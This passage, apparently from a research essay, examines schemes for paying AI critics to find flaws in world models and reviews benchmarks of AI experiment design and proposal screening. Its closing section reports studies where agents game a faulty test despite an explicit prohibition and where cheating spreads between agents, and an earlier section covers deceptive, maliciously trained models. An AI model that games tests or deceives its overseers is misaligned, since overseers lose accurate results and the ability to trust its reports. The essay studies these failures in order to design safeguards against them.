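Kong and colleagues show that a modified scheme can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. But in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that this can't be guaranteed if experts have other information to coordinate on and the principal doesn't know how their information is distributed. Students who grade each other's essays, for example, could all base their grades on length. AI critics could likewise coordinate on how confidently a proposal is written.

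Gao and colleagues recommend checking some reports against a trusted evaluation and paying a flat fee for the rest. If careful work costs an expert 10 and, when checked, earns 60 more than careless work, a one in six chance of a check is enough to cover the cost. They prove that, for a wide range of peer-prediction schemes, adding peer prediction to the unchecked reports never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it. This is good advice for claims that are expensive but possible to test. It works less well for untestable claims, because critics can usually tell which claims those are and know they won't be checked.

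### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a prediction market that never needs to observe the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own probability. After each report, the market has a small chance of closing. The final forecast then takes the place of the truth. If a forecaster moves the market from q₀ to q₁ and the final forecast is r, the payment is

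r·ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − r)·ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)).

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because nobody came after them, or too few people did, to judge their reports fairly.

The final forecaster has seen the most information, so their forecast should be the best available substitute for the truth. Earlier forecasters can influence it, which tempts them to mislead those who come later. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if each person is followed by enough informed forecasters to outweigh their influence. The proof also assumes that everyone is rational and indifferent to risk, starts with the same beliefs, and has information that is independent of everyone else's given the truth. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast and they all earn nothing, so this simple form of collusion is unattractive.

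Independence is the condition that a group of AI critics is most likely to break. Suppose they all learned from textbooks that wrongly treat this catalyst as permanent, and the market starts with a 5% chance of decay. One critic with better information raises it to 60%, but later critics don't believe the report and move it back to 5%, so the dissenter loses 0.70 units. If a laboratory had run the test and found decay, the same forecast would have earned ln 12 = 2.48 units. More forecasters would make this worse, since each would repeat the same error and make the final figure look better supported. Srinivasan and colleagues leave both the failure of independence and any test of the market on real people to future work.

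According to Lehmann, the organisers of a market on psychology replications ended up paying traders based on the market's final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market was right about 75% of the replications. But the traders had expected their payments to depend on the real results, so the episode doesn't show how they would have traded if they had known the final prices would be used instead.

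Evidence from language models is more encouraging. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests peer prediction, which scores a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict other models' answers. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious training, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Small models acting as ordinary judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models five to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew.

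Qiu and colleagues also relax the requirement that everyone start with the same beliefs. They prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the pool of models is large and varied enough. Their theorems don't cover collusion, and a pool of similar models that share a blind spot would not be varied enough. They could measure truthfulness only because their questions had known answers, and untestable criticisms don't have them.

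Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these schemes is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet for science, policy or business. One of the more promising results in his review comes from a study in which 1,284 people made forecasts under different payment rules. Some were paid for matching a panel of highly skilled forecasters, whose own pay depended on the real outcomes. They were about as accurate as people paid according to the outcomes themselves, and more accurate than people with no incentive for accuracy.

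A principal could copy that arrangement by recruiting a panel of critics who have done well on criticisms that a laboratory tested, then scoring everyone else's forecasts about untestable claims against the panel's forecasts. The panel's record would give some reason to trust it on similar questions, but much less on a mechanism unlike any the laboratory has tested.

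## Whether AI critics can design experiments that separate two accounts

A panel can have a good record on tested criticisms only if critics can design good tests. Many of these critics would be AI systems, which can examine a large model cheaply. They would have to suspect a missing mechanism, choose an experiment that would reveal it, and predict the result confidently enough to risk a deposit. Researchers have measured parts of this ability, mostly in simulated worlds. In the few studies where an AI critic attacks an incumbent model, nobody pays the critic for succeeding or charges it for failing.

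### Finding direct causes on a budget

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, tested AI agents on a simulation of online business experiments. Several variables may affect an outcome, either directly or only by changing another variable, and the agent has to name the direct causes and estimate their effects. It can spend a fixed budget on watching the system run or on experiments, which use more of the budget but let it set variables to values it chooses. The variables have random names, so the agent cannot guess the answer from general knowledge.

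A critic who disputes a causal link in a world model often needs an experiment that holds an intermediate cause constant, because a genuine result can otherwise mislead. Suppose impure feed damages a catalyst, and the damaged catalyst lowers a reactor's output. A laboratory that varies only the purity of the feed will see the output change, and may conclude that impurities lower it directly. To test that conclusion, the laboratory has to hold the catalyst's activity constant while it varies the purity.

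The agents mostly failed to run experiments that could separate two accounts. Across 3,802 attempts by 13 models, 94.5% of the errors that Liu and colleagues could attribute came from drawing conclusions without the necessary evidence, not from misreading evidence. This figure partly reflects how they counted. They treated a variable as untested if the agent had only observed it, and an agent that never tests a variable has no evidence to misread.

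Their trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 are more direct. Given data from controlled experiments, the model found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. Given the same amount of data from experiments that left the other variables free, it succeeded in nine, although it could have obtained better data in either case. Even when it was shown the full causal diagram and asked only for the size of each effect, it ran no controlled experiments in any of 15 attempts. In larger systems, it judged the variables it resolved about as well as before but left more unresolved, which is a concern for world models with thousands of variables.

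Liu and colleagues then tried to improve the agents without retraining them.

| Change | Systems solved | Controlled experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 125 times as large | Rose from 17% to 78% | None below the largest budget, and in only 15% of attempts at that budget |
| Limit on how much data one purchase can buy | Rose from 21% to 64% | Rose from 22% to 73% of attempts |
| Written five-step procedure, for three models | Reached 87%, 73% and 40% | Rose from none to between 2.7 and 4.5 per attempt |

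When the agents had more money, they tested more variables but still rarely held the others constant. The purchase limit worked because it set their sample size. Success peaked at a limit of seven samples, close to the 6.58 that an adequate test required. A principal could copy both remedies by fixing the size of each test and requiring critics to list what the laboratory must hold constant.

The best models no longer need this help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and solved all 15 systems in a common set. OpenAI has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The failures of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older mid-tier model, are therefore weak evidence about the best critics a principal could hire now. The task also doesn't require a language model. A conventional statistical program solved 299 of 300 trials at the standard budget by screening the variables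 and then running one controlled test on each.

### Twenty mechanisms for one reaction

A second benchmark is much closer to the reactor dispute. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) lists 20 ways in which a catalyst might turn a raw material into a product. In one, the catalyst keeps working, while in another it gradually becomes inactive by itself, much as the critic of the reactor model claims. The agent has to help identify the true mechanism in each of 200 simulated systems.

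The agent gets five rounds. In each, it chooses the starting concentrations of raw material, catalyst and product, and a simulator takes noisy readings at six times. A fitting program then scores how well each of the 20 mechanisms explains all the data so far. The agent sees these scores but not the readings. Its accuracy is the share of systems in which the true mechanism fits best after the fifth round, so accuracy depends only on how useful the chosen experiments were.

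| How the experiments were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% |
| Conditions spread evenly, fixed in advance | 46.5% |
| Standard optimisation program, using only the scores | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% |

Three of the ten language models clearly did better than both standard methods. A program that simulated every mechanism under 100 possible conditions, then chose the condition with the highest approximate expected information gain, did better than all of them. Developers have since released stronger models than any of the ten, so the gap may have narrowed.

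Kuroki and colleagues also had two AI judges rate the agents' written reasoning. Nearly all the agents could tell which mechanisms scored best, but the weaker ones had trouble turning the differences between mechanisms into a sharp prediction. In one system, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that a leading candidate mechanism needed a second molecule of raw material at one step. It proposed running the reaction with very little raw material, which should stall that mechanism but not its rivals. Mistral Large 3 had nearly the same candidates and suggested adding some product, which had little to do with the difference it had described.

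Kuroki and colleagues retested nine models with explicit instructions to compare the mechanisms and predict a different result for each. The written predictions of all nine improved, but accuracy did not clearly change for any of them. A principal who pays a fee for good designs should therefore calculate how far apart the predictions are, because a well-argued proposal may be for an ordinary experiment.

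In another variation, Kuroki and colleagues hid the mechanisms' definitions and showed only the labels M1 to M20 with their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best agent, still reached 60.5%. It could apparently choose useful conditions without knowing which mechanisms it was comparing, so its earlier success may not have depended on understanding them. A paid critic could not work this way, because it has to say in advance what its own account predicts.

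### Why the two findings differ

Differences between models don't explain the contrast. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36% of a harder set of systems in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, while Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 91%. The comparison is rough because each model was tested on its own set of 11 systems, but a model that leads on one benchmark can do badly on the other.

A better explanation is that the benchmarks leave different amounts of work to the agent. Kuroki and colleagues supply the candidate mechanisms, and their fitting program interprets the data. Each experiment is a separate run from known starting concentrations, so the agent cannot forget to hold something constant. In the causal benchmark, the agent has to decide which variables to test, which to hold constant, how much data to collect and when to stop, and a mistake in any of these decisions can make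 its answer wrong.

The standards of success differ too. Gemini 3.1 Pro compares well with methods that use no knowledge of chemistry, but after its five experiments the wrong mechanism still fitted best in 39% of the systems. Liu and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the list of causes is exactly right.

In these studies, a program with explicit equations or a fixed statistical procedure chose experiments better than nearly every language model. This helps the payment scheme, which already requires the critic to state its account precisely. Once the account is a set of equations, a program can search for the experiment that best separates it from the incumbent model. The critic's job is then to think of the missing mechanism, which neither benchmark tests. Kuroki and colleagues give their agents a list that includes the right answer, and in the causal benchmark every relevant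 variable is visible from the start.

### Critics with a statistics program

Several systems already divide the work this way. In the earliest, *CriticAL*, the language model reads a description of the incumbent model and the data, then writes a short piece of code that calculates a test statistic, such as the difference in spread between two groups. The program calculates the same statistic on many datasets simulated from the incumbent model. The criticism passes if the value from the real data would be very unusual among the simulated ones.

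One trial used artificial data on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. The radon level depended on the uranium in the ground and on the floor of the house, but the model being criticized left out the floor. Five of the system's 20 criticisms passed the significance test. Four identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth found a real mismatch but not its cause. An ordinary language model asked to criticize the same model recommended generic additions, and the revised models often included irrelevant variables such as soil type.

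A sound model given 24 independent checks at the 5% level would fail at least one of them 71% of the time. *CriticAL* therefore multiplies each p-value by the number of checks, and in trials on sound models its false alarm rate stayed close to the chosen level. But it works only with existing data, so it would have found nothing wrong with the reactor model in the first hour's records.

*auto-psych* adds the missing step by collecting new data. Its agents study which of two coin-flip sequences looks more random to people. They start with four theories from the psychological literature, and one agent writes 100 to 300 pairs of sequences. A program picks the pairs with the highest expected information gain, the system recruits 40 people online, and the results arrive within an hour. A critic then looks for faults in the best current model, and another agent proposes replacements.

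In three separate runs of three experiments each, the system found models that fitted people's answers better than any of the four original models, although in one run the improvement was slight. The winning models gave different accounts of how people think. In two runs, the model had people comparing the sequence to a mental picture of a typical random one, and in the third, it had them judging how likely a fair coin was to produce the sequence. The models' predictions typically differed by less than ten percentage points. The experiments did not settle which account was right, so a principal who had paid for all three runs would have better predictions but no agreed mechanism.

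The *auto-psych* critic tests a model with eight statistics, each at the 5% level, and its published procedure doesn't correct for multiple tests. If the tests were independent, a sound model would fail at least one about a third of the time. This does little harm in *auto-psych*, because a new model still has to fit the data better than the old one. But a scheme that paid for each significant criticism would pay for many false alarms.

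*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses the language model only to propose new models when the existing ones predict badly. Programs fit the models, compare them and choose experiments for which the models predict different results. In one set of trials, the system had to discover how the speed of an enzyme reaction depends on seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. It started with three measurements and chose 22 more.

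One of these reactions shows how the system handles a structural flaw. After six experiments and again after 15, even the best model predicted too badly, so the program prompted the language model for more candidates. The second request produced a law that sharply reduced the error. No one had listed the right mechanism beforehand, but the failed predictions showed that something was missing. In the payment scheme, critics would then supply the new candidates, and the principal would not have to judge whether they were plausible until they had fitted the data.

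Murphy's system needed fewer experiments to predict well than the alternatives he tried, for enzymes and for simulated diabetes patients. A language model that received the same data and predicted the results directly did worse, so the advantage did not come only from choosing better experiments. All these trials used one language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Murphy has not studied how much the choice of model matters.

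His main measure of success is predictive accuracy, which can hide mistakes about mechanism. For one reaction, the system found the true law but multiplied it by three factors that did not belong, and still predicted accurately. For another, it chose a law of the wrong form and missed the accuracy target, which a competing method met. A verifier that relied on such a law would need to know how it behaves under untested conditions.

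### Limiting false findings over repeated tests

To combine successive tests, the POPPER system of Huang and colleagues converts each p-value, p, into a factor, e, that multiplies a running score:

e = κ·p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1.

In the published example about the gene ZAP70, the numbers match κ = ½, which makes the factor 1/(2√p). A p-value of 1 halves the score, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, 0.05 multiplies it by 2.2 and 0.01 multiplies it by 5. When there is nothing to find, every p-value is equally likely and the factor averages exactly 1, so the score behaves like the running account in Shafer's proposal. The system requires a score of 10 to keep false findings to 10%. Reaching that score takes three results at the 5% level.

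The published total for ZAP70 fits the formula only if the third test, which gave no usable result, was also assigned a p-value of 1. Treating unusable tests this way would be a sensible rule for paid critics, who could otherwise abandon any test that was going badly.

Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any relationship between the columns. They used one collection of questions from several sciences and two collections about genes that regulate immune proteins. They aimed for at most 10% false findings.

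| Method | Mixed sciences | First protein | Second protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13% | 34% | 30% |
| Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values | 31% | 26% | 17% |

On unshuffled data, POPPER confirmed about 60% of the true hypotheses. Nine biologists and bioinformaticians who worked on one set of questions had error and success rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long.

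The protection also depends on how well the language model designs and runs the tests. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, false findings rose to 23% in the mixed collection and 78% for the first protein. With OpenAI's o1, they were 9% and 3%. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But neither model was paid to find anything, and a critic with money at stake has a reason to choose an analysis that produces a finding. The principal should therefore calculate the p-values itself or agree on the code before the data arrive.

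The relevance check would need similar care. The language model that performs it rated 85% of a sample of tests as strongly relevant, while three of the system's developers rated 77% that way. A paid critic would learn to write proposals that such a model rates as relevant.

### Screening proposals

A lottery over tests works only if somebody screens the proposals first. AI systems could do this cheaply, but so far they have judged research poorly. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

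With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors better than guessing, so the drop in November may be partly noise. But suppose these rates held for criticisms of a world model, and the principal put eight proposals through a knockout that discards half in each round. The best proposal would survive all three rounds 22% of the time with a judge that is 60% accurate, and 46% of the time with one that is 77% accurate. Picking a proposal at random would select the best one 12.5% of the time.

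In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six frontier models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments, ranked them and forecast whether each would reach a stated threshold. A separate program attempted all of them. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 to be sound, valuable and new. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the first experiment each agent had written down.

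The forecasts were more useful than the rankings. They were more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such experiments succeed, which supports asking critics for probabilities. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the registered plans forecast about as well as the agent that designed the experiments. A principal might therefore get the same forecast from its own copy of the critic's model, and should pay mainly for the criticism.

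Training on scientists' ratings can improve an AI screener. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compares AI and scientists' judgements of which ideas are more novel, feasible or likely to be true. The best ready-made scoring model agreed with the scientists 49% to 55% of the time, depending on the question. Models trained on scientists' ratings agreed 62% to 69% of the time.

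But a screener trained to agree with experts may also learn to reject mechanisms that experts consider far-fetched, which are the ones a world model is most likely to omit. Once enough past criticisms have been tested in the laboratory, the principal would do better to train the screener on which ones survived. Until then, a program can do much of the screening by applying the fixed rules for the design fee and LLM-IDEA's check that some permitted experiment could separate the two accounts. The principal could then choose at random from the proposals that pass.

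### How cheating spreads

Paid critics might also learn to collect rewards without finding flaws, and teach each other how. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test. They could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault, but their instructions forbade code that passed it.

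Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams that shared a record of accepted and rejected code, 33% broke it in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid found that the difference came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, a promise to accept any code that passed the visible tests. When 68 agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 (44%) broke the rule.

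A settlement rule is the same kind of promise. If the principal pays for any reading below 0.80, a critic may look for ways to get a low reading that are unrelated to catalyst decay, such as asking for a type of sample that often spoils. A clause forbidding this would probably not be enough, since Vaid's agents ignored an explicit prohibition. Checking the sample and the sensor would help more, because the trick would then fail.

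Examples had an even stronger effect than the wording. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did little to stop others from cheating, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Critics need to see that the principal pays what it owes, but a public archive of successful proposals would also show other critics any trick that worked. The principal could publish the payments and test results immediately and hold back the full proposals until it had checked them for loopholes. It should hold back rejected proposals too, since a failed attempt to cheat also gives other critics the idea.

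Paid critics would have fewer opportunities to use tricks than Vaid's agents, who wrote the code that the tests judged. A critic names the experiment but does not run it, and loses its deposit if the trick fails. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes. A principal that discovers a successful trick should assume that other critics know it, and recheck recent payments before running another test.
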